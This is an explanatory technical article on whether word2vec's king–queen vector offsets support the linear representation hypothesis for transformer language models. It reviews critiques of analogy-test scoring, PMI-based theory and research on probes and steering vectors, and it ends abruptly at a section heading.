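# From word2vec offsets to linear concept directions in transformer language models

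## What are vector offsets, and what is a linear direction in a language model?

A word embedding is a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, that represents a word. In 2013 researchers at Google published word2vec, a fast method for learning such vectors from text. In a famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". Large language models, the later systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work differently, but many researchers who study their internals think that they also store concepts as directions in a space of numbers. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Explanations of it often start with the king and queen example, as Chris Olah's does in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). How much the word2vec result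 supports the hypothesis depends on what exactly the result shows and what the hypothesis claims.

### Static embeddings and offsets

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) proposed two versions of word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One averages the vectors of the words around a gap and uses the average to predict the missing word. The other, skip-gram, predicts the nearby words from the one in the middle. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, so words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Embeddings of this kind are called static because each word has a single vector, which stays the same in every sentence.

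Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, and it depends only on their directions, not their lengths. It is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

An offset is the difference between the vectors of two related words, such as woman − man. If queen − king equals woman − man, the four words form the corners of a parallelogram. Suppose that vectors had only two entries, with man at (1, −1), woman at (1, 1), king at (4, −1) and queen at (4, 1.2). The offset woman − man is (0, 2), and adding it to king gives (4, 1). This is slightly different from queen, but its cosine similarity with queen is 0.999, compared with 0.88 for king, 0.86 for woman and 0.51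 for man.

For an analogy of the form "a is to a∗ as b is to b∗", the standard test computes b − a + a∗ and checks whether b∗ is the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result. This score was later named 3CosAdd. The test assumes that the offsets a∗ − a and b∗ − b are parallel (*Analogies minus analogy test*, 2020). Mikolov and colleagues also excluded a, a∗ and b from the search. This doesn't affect the toy example, but it changes the results considerably in real embeddings.

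The king and queen example is slightly older than word2vec. Mikolov and colleagues took it from a paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, who found it in the vectors of a recurrent neural network, an earlier type of language model that processes a text one word at a time. So the example originally came from a language model, though from its fixed table of word vectors and not from its internal states as it processes a sentence.

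### Hidden states in a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, the standard architecture (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how it does so in terms that much of the later literature uses.

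Each token starts as a vector, a row from an embedding table, much as in word2vec. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the 2020 model GPT-3. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token position and one layer is a hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary also has an unembedding, a vector used to score it as the next token. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with each unembedding to get that token's score, then converts the scores into probabilities.

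Compare "They walked to the river bank" with "They walked to the savings bank". Word2vec has a single vector for bank, which has to serve for both. The transformer also begins with the same vector for bank in both sentences, but its attention heads then add information from "river" in one and from "savings" in the other, and the hidden states diverge. (The telling word has to come before "bank", because models of this type work from left to right.)

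An offset is less definite in a transformer than in word2vec because the hidden state for a word such as "king" depends on the sentence and the layer. Anyone who subtracts one state from another has to choose both. A transformer also contains two static tables, the embeddings at the bottom and the unembeddings at the top, and the old analogy test applies to them almost unchanged. But results about those tables may not hold for the layers between them. Elhage and colleagues found that both tables mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for what the layers compute.

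### The strong and the weak hypothesis

A concept direction is a single vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the present use of the hypothesis to the claim in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. "Feature" here covers almost any concept or relation someone might look for. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

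The 2022 wording could mean all features or only some. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or the vast majority that way. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, because even a long list of confirmed cases is weak evidence about the features nobody has found.

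Lee and colleagues state the strong form as a claim about "all" features, without qualification, so one good counterexample refutes it. The weak form says only that "some" features are directions, so whenever a feature turns out not to be one, a defender can reply that it was never among the "some". They propose making the claim about one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer, over a named set of texts. The 2013 result fits this form well because it concerned particular relations in a particular set of vectors.

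### Four claims that share a name

Even for a single feature, "linear" can mean different things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims about different mathematical objects. Four of them matter for the comparison with word2vec:

- Paired states differ by a constant displacement. Take counterfactual pairs, meaning words or texts that differ only in the concept of interest, and subtract one hidden state from the other. The claim is that the difference is about the same vector v for every pair.
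- A linear probe can read the concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor that researchers train on hidden states. It multiplies the state h by a vector of weights w and adds a constant, and the claim is that the resulting number reveals the concept.
- Adding a vector controls the concept. Someone adds a steering vector to the hidden states while the model runs, and the output changes in the intended way.
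- Hidden states are sums of feature vectors. Each feature i has its own vector aᵢ, and the whole state is h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is how strongly the text expresses feature i.

The word2vec result resembles the claim about constant displacement, which Yao and colleagues credit to the word-vector work of 2013. It also fits the claim about sums. If states are sums, then two texts that differ only in feature i have states that differ by a multiple of aᵢ, because all the other terms cancel, and the same change always produces the same multiple. But a constant offset doesn't show that states are sums, because a gender offset could be constant even if the rest of the vector had no additive structure. A plain sum also doesn't record order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same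 as a sum for 2, 7 and 1, so an additive account needs some other way to record each item's position.

A constant displacement v does not guarantee a good probe. Queen lies further along v than king, and woman further than man, but king might already lie further along v than woman for unrelated reasons. In that case, no single threshold along v would separate all the female words from all the male ones.

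The vector used to read a concept from a model's state can also differ from the vector that writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two features, cat and happy. For example, suppose a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the state and a happy text adds (1, 1). A probe that responds to cat and ignores happy must be at right angles to (1, 1), so we can use (1, −1). The matching probe for happy is (0, 1). Each probe responds only to its own feature, but the cat probe points 45 degrees away from the vector that cat adds. Adding the cat probe to the state to steer the model toward cats would therefore raise the cat reading by 2 but also lower the happy reading by 1.

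Garg and colleagues also prove that states can be sums of feature vectors without being easy to read linearly. Suppose a layer stores m features, at most k of which are active in any one text. If the decoder can be non-linear, it is enough for the number of neurons to be proportional to k log(m/k). If linear probes must recover every feature, the number must grow roughly with k². Doubling k therefore about doubles the neurons needed for a non-linear decoder and nearly quadruples them for linear probes. Linear readability is more demanding, but either way a layer can store far more features than it has neurons.

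Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often treat them as the same kind of thing. Yao and colleagues object that the two behave differently when the coordinates change. Stretching one axis by a factor of two doubles a displacement along it, but the probe weight on that axis has to halve to give the same reading. Matching the two therefore requires choosing how to measure angles and lengths, and the causal inner product is one proposed choice.

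### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues find that researchers often conflate the two. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection. If no later projection picks up the part of the state that holds the information, the information has no effect on the output, however well a probe can recover it.

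One of the best-known probing results comes from a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate. When Nanda and colleagues probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. So a probe may fail only because the experimenter chose the wrong concept. But even 99% accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose a move.

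To show that a model uses a concept encoded in its hidden state, researchers have to intervene. They change the hidden state so that it encodes a different value of the concept, run the rest of the model, and check whether the output changes to match the new value.

### Three routes from word2vec to language models

Word2vec and language models both learn from which words occur near which others, so the 2013 result could support a claim about transformers if those shared statistics produce the offsets. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. At best, such a model can approximate a table of the log-probability of each next token given the current one. They note the parallel with a 2014 finding by Levy and Goldberg that many early word embeddings are compressed versions of a similar table. Every full-size transformer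 also contains this direct path, so if such tables produce offsets, we might expect to find them there. But in a deep model the direct path mostly seems to supply what the rest of the model leaves out, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An explanation that extends to the middle layers must also cover states that depend on context.

Another approach is to look for the same arithmetic inside transformers by choosing sentences, layers and token positions and running the analogy test on hidden states. Zhang and McCoy did this with sentences that differ only in their subject or object. If the hidden states pass, word2vec is the first case of a recurring pattern. The strength of that evidence depends on how many relations and models the pattern covers, and on whether the test is hard to pass by accident. Even a clear pass would show a constant displacement, but not whether the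 model uses it.

The remaining route is a shared causal role, in which adding an offset between hidden states while the model is running would make it continue as if the concept had changed, for instance by writing "queen" instead of "king". This would be the most informative finding about how a language model works, but word2vec helps least here. The analogy test compares word vectors from a finished table without running the network that produced them, so the 2013 result is no evidence about causes. It suggests which vector to try, but experiments on transformers have to show whether adding it works and why.

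## What do the word2vec analogy tests show once their scoring is examined?

Mikolov and colleagues backed the king and queen example with 19,544 analogy questions, which later papers call the Google test set. They listed word pairs for 14 relations and formed each question by joining two pairs from the same list. For example, 68 pairs of American cities and states yielded about 2,500 questions. Five relations are semantic: two lists of capitals and countries, plus currencies, US cities and states, and male and female words. The other nine are syntactic and include plurals, past tenses and superlatives. An answer was correct only if it matched the listed word exactly, so synonyms counted as errors. The vocabularies ranged from tens of thousands of words to a million, so random guessing would get almost no questions right.

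The best model, a skip-gram with 1,000 numbers per word trained on about six billion words of news, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly and did about equally well on semantic and syntactic questions. Vectors from a recurrent network, the type of model in which the king and queen example first appeared, did much worse, especially on semantic questions. When both types of model were trained on the same smaller body of text, the recurrent network's vectors got 9% of the semantic questions and 36% of the syntactic ones right, compared with 55% and 59% for skip-gram.

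The rule that turns the computed vector into a word determines whether an accuracy of 65.6% is direct evidence that the offsets within a relation are parallel.

### What the score adds up

*Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) named this rule 3CosAdd. It picks the word nearest to b − a + a∗, excluding a, a∗ and b. Mikolov and colleagues mention the exclusion only in a parenthesis. It rules out answers like "king", which nobody who understood the question would give, but it can also hide a complete failure of the offset.

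Suppose that man is at (−1, 3), woman at (1, 3), king at (4, 1) and queen at (4, 3). The offset from man to woman is (2, 0) and the offset from king to queen is (0, 2). These offsets are at right angles, so the vectors share no gender direction. King − man + woman is (6, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.997 with king, 0.89 with queen, 0.47 with woman and −0.16 with man. King is the nearest word, but the scoring rule excludes it, so the answer is queen and the question counts as correct. The answer would be queen even without the offset, because queen is king's nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 0.92, and adding the offset lowers that similarity to 0.89.

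Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar give the algebra behind this in *Analogies minus analogy test*. Write p for the offset a∗ − a and q for the offset b∗ − b. Leaving vector lengths aside, the score of the right answer is

(b + p) · b∗ = b · b∗ + p · q + p · b

The first term is the similarity between b and the answer. Only the second term depends on whether the two offsets agree, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third doesn't involve the answer. In the example above, the terms are 19, 0 and 8. In Google's published word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term was large compared with the others. The second term was positive on average in every relation they tried, but almost always smaller than the first.

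The same algebra shows when the exception matters. If all word vectors have length 1, the right answer beats b only when p · q is greater than 1 − cos(b, b∗). The squared length of q is 2(1 − cos(b, b∗)), so if p is as long as q, the cosine between the two offsets must be above 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. In the word2vec vectors, the average cosine between offsets is below 0.3 even for the most regular type of relation. The offsets fail to move the result away from b because their directions differ too much. Some earlier critics had suspected that the offsets were too short, but Fournier and colleagues found them to be about as long as the word vectors.

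### Analogies without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the Google analogy questions on skip-gram vectors without the usual rule that excludes the three question words as answers. The nearest word to b − a + a∗ (e.g. king − man + woman) was b (king) in 93% of cases and a∗ (woman) in another 5%.

Excluding the input words is reasonable in a program meant to solve analogies, but Linzen objects that the program's success is then weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors. To find out how much weaker, Linzen tried rules that don't add the offset to b. One returns the nearest neighbour of b and ignores the other two words. Another ignores only a and looks for a word similar to both a∗ and b. A third subtracts the offset from b.

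Averaged over the 14 relations, 3CosAdd scored 0.60, the nearest neighbour of b about 0.24 and the rule that ignores a about 0.31. 3CosAdd beat both baselines on every relation, so the offset does contribute, but the margin varied enormously. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that "bananas" is close to "banana". The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so success there is much better evidence of a real offset.

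Linzen also ran each question backwards. The offset from "debugging" to "debug" is the offset from "debug" to "debugging" with its sign changed, so reversal would make no difference if the test measured only how parallel the offsets are. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, with drops from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for US cities. Across relations, these changes correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline. The score therefore depends a good deal on how crowded the region around the answer is.

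Judging models by their margin over the baselines instead of their raw accuracy can reverse a comparison between them. Linzen trained three sets of vectors that differed in how many surrounding words counted as context. The set with the narrowest context had the lowest average accuracy, 0.53, but the widest margin over the baselines, so it gave the best evidence for consistent offsets.

Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured the offset's contribution in bits, each of which halves the number of candidate words. Picking one word from 400,000 takes about 18.6 bits. On the Google set, knowing that the answer is close to b supplied 15.3 bits on average, and the offset added another 1.8, which cut the remaining candidates by a factor of about 3.5. The offset supplied 5.1 bits for superlatives but only 0.5 for plurals, which agrees with Linzen's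 baselines. Even 1.8 bits can matter a lot, because a bit counts the same whether it eliminates 200,000 remote words or the last wrong candidate. For common capitals, 1.7 bits from the offset raised Montalvão's estimate of accuracy from 25.5% to 80.2%.

### A broader set of relations

The Google set is also narrow. Its two lists of capitals and countries supply 57% of the semantic questions, so one relation can dominate the average. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to correct this. It has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each. Ten relations are inflections (student : students), and ten are derivations, which add a prefix or suffix to make a new word (life : lifeless). Ten are lexical, such as synonyms and parts of wholes, and ten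 are encyclopedic, covering facts about the world such as capitals, animal sounds and people's occupations. Where several answers are reasonable, BATS accepts any of them.

Gladkova and colleagues tested GloVe, a method similar to word2vec that had the best published score on the Google set at the time. Their GloVe vectors got 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. A second model, which they built directly from counts of which words occur together, averaged 22.1% on BATS. They published its accuracy for each relation, which varied widely. It got 77% on capitals, 71% on regular plurals and on participles (follow : following), and 61% on comparatives. It got 25% on male and female words, the relation behind king and queen. It got 16% on synonyms such as sofa and couch, and 0% on animals and their shelters and on nouns ending in -less.

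The pattern is similar in word2vec. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) tested skip-gram vectors on BATS with 3CosAdd and got 61.0% on inflections, 26.5% on encyclopedic relations, 11.2% on derivations and 9.1% on lexical relations. On this broader test, the method does well on inflections and a few factual relations, above all capitals, but not on most others.

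One reason is that a constant offset can represent only one-to-one relations exactly. Stockton and Sacramento are both in California. If adding the same vector v to each city gave its state, then Stockton + v and Sacramento + v would both equal California, and the two cities would need identical vectors. The reverse direction is worse, because California − v is a single point and can't equal two different city vectors. Linzen gives this as the likely reason US cities did so badly when the analogies were reversed. One-to-one relations, such as country to capital or verb to participle, don't have this problem.

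But a one-to-one relation doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Accuracy on common capitals also fell a lot when Linzen reversed the analogies, and the count-based model scored only 2% on animals and their young (such as cat and kitten), a relation that is close to one-to-one.

The exclusion rule also makes word2vec look worse at many-to-one relations than it is. Drozd and colleagues discuss the question "Plato is to philosopher as Hegel is to what?" The rule excludes the obvious answer, "philosopher", because it appears in the question, and the model answered "theorist". In Fournier and colleagues' figures, allowing input words as answers sharply lowers word2vec's accuracy on inflections but slightly raises its average on encyclopedic relations, from 19.8% to 20.3%. The increase may be because some of the correct answers are input words.

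### Better rules and more examples

Some of the failures come from the way 3CosAdd combines similarities and not from the vectors. Levy and Goldberg showed that, for vectors of length 1, it picks the word x that maximises

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a∗)

The scoring favors a word that is similar to king and to woman but not to man. One large similarity can outweigh the other two. For the country that matches Baghdad as England matches London, both models returned Mosul, an Iraqi city. In the word2vec vectors, Mosul's similarity to Baghdad was 0.755, while Iraq's was 0.631. Iraq was more similar than Mosul to England and less similar to London, but only by 0.02 and 0.01, too little to make up the difference.

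They proposed multiplying the similarities to b and a∗ and dividing by the similarity to a, which gives small differences more weight and makes Iraq the top answer. The change raised accuracy on the Google set from 62.7% to 66.7%, but it doesn't answer Linzen's criticism, because the new rule still relies on similarity to b and still excludes the input words.

Averaging offsets over many pairs helps because the offset of a single pair includes whatever is peculiar to those two words. For example, Queen is also the name of a band, as Drozd and colleagues point out, so the word's vector partly reflects contexts in which "king" never occurs. If each offset is a shared vector plus something peculiar to the pair, averaging should preserve the shared part and reduce the rest. Mikolov and colleagues had already found that averaging ten examples added about 10 percentage points to the accuracy of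 their best models. Drozd and colleagues averaged over nearly all of the 50 pairs in each BATS relation. For skip-gram, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 69.8% on inflections and from 26.5% to 34.6% on encyclopedic relations, but only from 9.1% to 9.6% on lexical relations, possibly because those have little shared offset to recover.

Drozd and colleagues then dropped the offset. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to recognise the kind of word the answer should be, such as a capital city, and multiplied the probability it gave each candidate by the candidate's similarity to b. With skip-gram vectors, this method scored 87.2% on inflections and 45.6% on derivations, and the derivation score was four times that of 3CosAdd. The vectors therefore contained a good deal of information about word formation that 3CosAdd did not recover. In this case, a linear probe can read a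 property even though adding a constant offset to a word's vector seldom leads to its partner.

### Measuring the offsets themselves

Levy and Goldberg tried a more direct approach that ignores the similarity between b and the answer and compares only the directions of the offsets. It chooses the word x for which x − b is most nearly parallel to a∗ − a. This rule got only 14.5% on the Google set because, they explain, many words lie in roughly the feminine direction from king without being royal. In another test, where the choice was among a few dozen word pairs that were already related, the same rule beat 3CosAdd by 45% to 38%. So direction carries information about the relation, but not enough to find one word in a whole vocabulary.

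Fournier and colleagues therefore measured how parallel the offsets are instead of looking for the right word. They averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of offsets within a relation. This average needs a baseline because it can be positive even when the words are paired wrongly. If country names occupy one region of the space and capitals another, every vector from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, so France → Beijing is about as parallel to China → Paris as France → Paris is to China → Beijing.

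So they shuffled the second words within each relation and compared the cosines among true offsets with those among shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that a cosine drawn at random from the true set is higher than one drawn from the shuffled set. It is 0.5 if the correct pairing makes no difference and 1 if every true cosine is higher. The results for word2vec on BATS were:

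| Type of relation | 3CosAdd, inputs barred | 3CosAdd, inputs allowed | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

As expected, offsets between random words had a mean cosine of zero, and mismatched relations had a pairing consistency of 0.5. Against these baselines, the regularity in inflections is real and quite strong. Derivations are less regular, but more so than their near-total failure under 3CosAdd suggested. Encyclopedic relations have the second-highest mean cosine, but nearly all of it remains after the word pairings are shuffled.

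Encyclopedic relations thus score higher than derivations with 3CosAdd, but well below them on pairing consistency. Which embeddings score best also depends on the measure. Numberbatch, a set of embeddings made from text and a hand-built knowledge graph, got only 36.0% on inflections with 3CosAdd, about half of word2vec's score. Its pairing consistency was 0.924, the highest of the six sets that Fournier and colleagues compared. They conclude that researchers should stop using the analogy test, but that the regularities it was meant to detect do exist.

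### What remains of the 2013 result

After these corrections, the static vectors support a weaker claim than the parallelogram model, in which every pair in a relation has the same offset. Each pair's offset combines a component shared across the relation with a larger component specific to that pair. If the offsets are equally long and the pair-specific components are unrelated to each other, the mean cosine between offsets equals the shared component's fraction of an offset's squared length. That fraction is about 30% for inflections and 3% for lexical relations. The 30% figure is far above chance and explains why averaging offsets across pairs works.

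How much the shuffled baseline counts against word2vec depends on the claim being tested. Offsets that stay parallel when the pairs are shuffled are no evidence that the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country. But a direction that separates capitals from countries in general is a concept direction in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, and France → Beijing is as good an example of it as France → Paris. The encyclopedic offsets are therefore better evidence for concept directions than their pairing consistency of 0.559 suggests. However, this evidence is about classes of words, while the king and queen example is usually taken to show that adding a vector can turn one particular word into its partner.

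Fournier and colleagues also applied their measure to the static input embeddings of two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2. For inflections, pairing consistency was 0.821 in BERT, close to word2vec, and 0.651 in GPT-2. For encyclopedic relations, which in BATS include capitals and male-female pairs such as king and queen, it was 0.569 in BERT and 0.513 in GPT-2. On average, GPT-2's offsets for these relations were barely more regular than those of shuffled pairs. The layers above may still compute such offsets from context, but only tests on hidden states can show whether they do.

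## Why do word embeddings contain offsets, and should transformers inherit them?

Word2vec isn't trained to solve analogies, but its offsets between word pairs with the same inflection share a component far more than chance would predict. Whether we should expect a transformer to learn this component too depends on which statistics of text produce it and whether next-token prediction captures them.

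### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] = log [P(c | w) / P(c)]

P(w, c) is the probability of finding w and c within a few words of each other, and P(c | w) is the share of w's neighbours that are c. Suppose "crown" makes up 0.1% of all neighbours but 0.8% of the neighbours of "king". "Crown" is then eight times as common near "king" as in general, so the PMI of the two words is log₂ 8 = 3. The PMI is zero if two words occur independently and negative if they occur together less often than they would by chance.

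Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, sets out how word2vec comes to approximate this quantity. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, w for when the word is in the middle and c for when it is a neighbour. Users normally keep w and discard c. In the common version of skip-gram, the training data mix real pairs of neighbours with k times as many pairs in which the second word is random. The model has to tell the two kinds apart, with the dot product w · c as its score. The best score for this task is the log of the odds that a pair is real. Real pairs turn up in proportion to P(w, c) and random ones in proportion to k P(w) P(c), so the best score is

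w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that training word2vec amounts to factorising a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values. Training finds two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce the table, up to a constant. The match can only be approximate. Allen notes that an exact match would typically need vectors with as many entries as there are words, often more than 100,000, while real embeddings have between 100 and 1,000.

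### The condition for a parallelogram

If we subtract queen's PMI with a context word c from king's, P(c) cancels:

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)]

The constant log k cancels as well. If the factorisation were exact, the dot product of the offset king − queen with each context vector would equal this log ratio. Two offsets that have the same dot product with every context vector must be identical, provided the context vectors span the space. So king − queen equals man − woman if, for every context word c,

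log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)] = log [P(c | man) / P(c | woman)]

In other words, replacing "queen" with "king" has to change the probability of each neighbouring word by the same factor as replacing "woman" with "man". These invented counts of neighbours meet the condition:

| | he | she | crown | street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 40 | 10 | 45 | 5 | 100 |
| queen | 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 100 |
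| man | 640 | 160 | 10 | 190 | 1,000 |
| woman | 160 | 640 | 10 | 190 | 1,000 |

"He" makes up 40% of king's neighbours and 10% of queen's, a ratio of 4. The ratio is also 4 for man and woman, at 64% and 16%. The king-to-queen and man-to-woman ratios are both 1/4 for "she" and 1 for "crown" and "street". "Man" is ten times as frequent as "king" and rarely occurs near "crown", but neither fact affects the ratios. The base-2 PMI values for "he", "she", "crown" and "street", in that order, are (0.05, −1.95, 3.17, −1.83) for king, (0.73, −1.27, −2.32, 0.10) for man and (−1.27, 0.73, −2.32, 0.10) for woman. King − man + woman gives (−1.95, 0.05, 3.17, −1.83), which is the row for queen.

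Real counts match this pattern only approximately. Because of the band Queen, "guitar" might be eight times as likely near "queen" as near "king", but equally likely near "woman" and "man". The offset queen − king would then have an entry of 3 for "guitar", where woman − man has 0. Such mismatches make up the component of an offset specific to one pair, while contexts where the ratios agree make up the shared component.

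Earlier explanations of the parallelogram treat the mismatches differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) assumed equal ratios and derived equal offsets for vectors that preserve the whole PMI table. Arora and colleagues (2016) modelled a text as a slow random walk through a space of meanings, in which a word is more likely the better its vector matches the current position. Their proof that moderate mismatches do little harm requires word vectors to point evenly in all directions. Allen objects that their theory ties the length of a word's vector to its frequency in a way that real embeddings do not show. Allen and Hospedales (2019) used the idea of paraphrase from Gittens and colleagues, in which one word paraphrases a set of words if both predict the same neighbours. Gittens and colleagues had to assume that all words are equally common, which is far from true.

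### Words as lists of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the equal ratios from a simple model of meaning. The model represents each word as a list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal and masculine or feminine. Each attribute multiplies the probability that two words occur together by a factor that depends only on their values for that attribute. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute.

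Suppose gender has a strength of 0.6, so its factors are 1.6 and 0.4. Any masculine word is then four times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and four times as likely near "man" as near "woman". The other attributes contribute equally to "king" and "queen", so they cancel in the ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. A word's vector is therefore a sum of attribute directions with plus or minus signs, and the analogies are exact.

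The model reproduces four observations that other researchers had made about real embeddings. The strongest directions in a co-occurrence table already separate recognisable aspects of meaning, and in the model each of them corresponds to one attribute. Analogies improve as the vectors gain dimensions and then level off, which in the model happens once there are enough dimensions to represent every attribute. Vectors built from the logarithm of the table do better than those built from the raw table. The raw table also contains directions for products of attributes, such as one that separates royal women and non-royal men from everyone else, and these directions keep the four words of an analogy from forming a parallelogram.

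The remaining observation is the most informative about where offsets come from. Korchinski and colleagues recount that Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed from the training text the sentences containing both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", and the analogy survived. In a model with eight binary attributes there are 256 possible words, and each has one partner that differs from it only in gender. Removing all the gender pairs therefore deletes one of the 256 entries in each row of the table, and the remaining entries for "king" still show that it is masculine. Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on co-occurrences from Wikipedia by setting the entries for the paired words to zero, and accuracy barely fell.

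So the offset comes from how each word relates to the rest of the vocabulary, and doesn't depend on texts that mention kings and queens together. Any method that compresses those relations well should recover it. The effect also persists when much of the data is missing. In a version with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added noise. Analogies still worked very well with vectors of 12 or more dimensions.

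The main simplification in Korchinski and colleagues' model is that attributes act independently, so that gender has the same effect on the neighbours of royal and non-royal words. They also acknowledge that words with several senses, such as "bank", complicate the model. Without noise, the model predicts a cosine of 1 between offsets for the same relation, whereas Fournier and colleagues measured about 0.3 for inflections in word2vec and less for other relations. The model explains why these offsets share a component and why that component is robust, but not why it is so small.

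### From neighbouring words to next tokens

Similar algebra applies to the output of a transformer. After a text x, the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final hidden state and g(y) is the token's unembedding. The log ratio of two tokens' probabilities is therefore

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

Outputs of this form are called log-linear. The context is now the whole preceding text instead of a single neighbouring word, which makes the parallelogram condition much harder to meet. The ratio of the probability of "king" to that of "queen" would have to equal the ratio for "man" and "woman" after every text. But after "Long live the", only the king-queen ratio depends on who is on the throne.

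Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, examine when training would produce parallel offsets anyway. They too describe each token as a list of binary concepts, and they assume that every combination of concepts has its own token. The preceding text determines some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is masculine. Their analysis leaves out the transformer's layers and instead gives each kind of context and each token a vector that training can adjust freely.

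Their first result resembles the PMI argument. If the learned odds of masculine to feminine are the same after every text that leaves gender open, then the gender offsets of all tokens are parallel, at least within the subspace that the vectors for those texts span. This condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real text often violates it. For example, "The nurse is a" and "The plumber is a" both leave gender open but suggest different odds.

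The second result, which doesn't need equal odds, concerns texts that make gender clear, where one member of each pair should have a probability of zero. A softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero, so training can always reduce the loss a little by increasing the gap between the two scores. In effect, every gender offset, such as man − woman or king − queen, has to separate the masculine texts from the feminine ones. Many vectors would do so, but gradient descent, the standard training method, converges on the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. This tendency to favour one solution among many is called implicit bias. Because the two groups are the same for every gender offset, the offsets all converge on the same direction.

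The proof covers only part of the training problem. It applies only to texts that determine the one concept and nothing else, uses a simplified loss, and describes the limit as training continues indefinitely. In one version, the text vectors stay fixed. In another, they are also trained, starting at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, and the offset between the two kinds of text aligns with the offset between the tokens.

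Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with three to seven concepts and random dependencies among them. The average cosine between offsets for the same concept was still at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, unembedding offsets for the same concept were more closely aligned than offsets for different concepts, which were nearly at right angles. The average difference between the final hidden states of French and Spanish sentences also lined up better with the offset between French and Spanish words than with offsets for unrelated concepts. But the cosines were lower than in the simulations, possibly because some abstract concepts need more than one dimension. The experiments therefore support a tendency toward parallel offsets rather than the perfect alignment in the theorem.

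### Models with the same outputs

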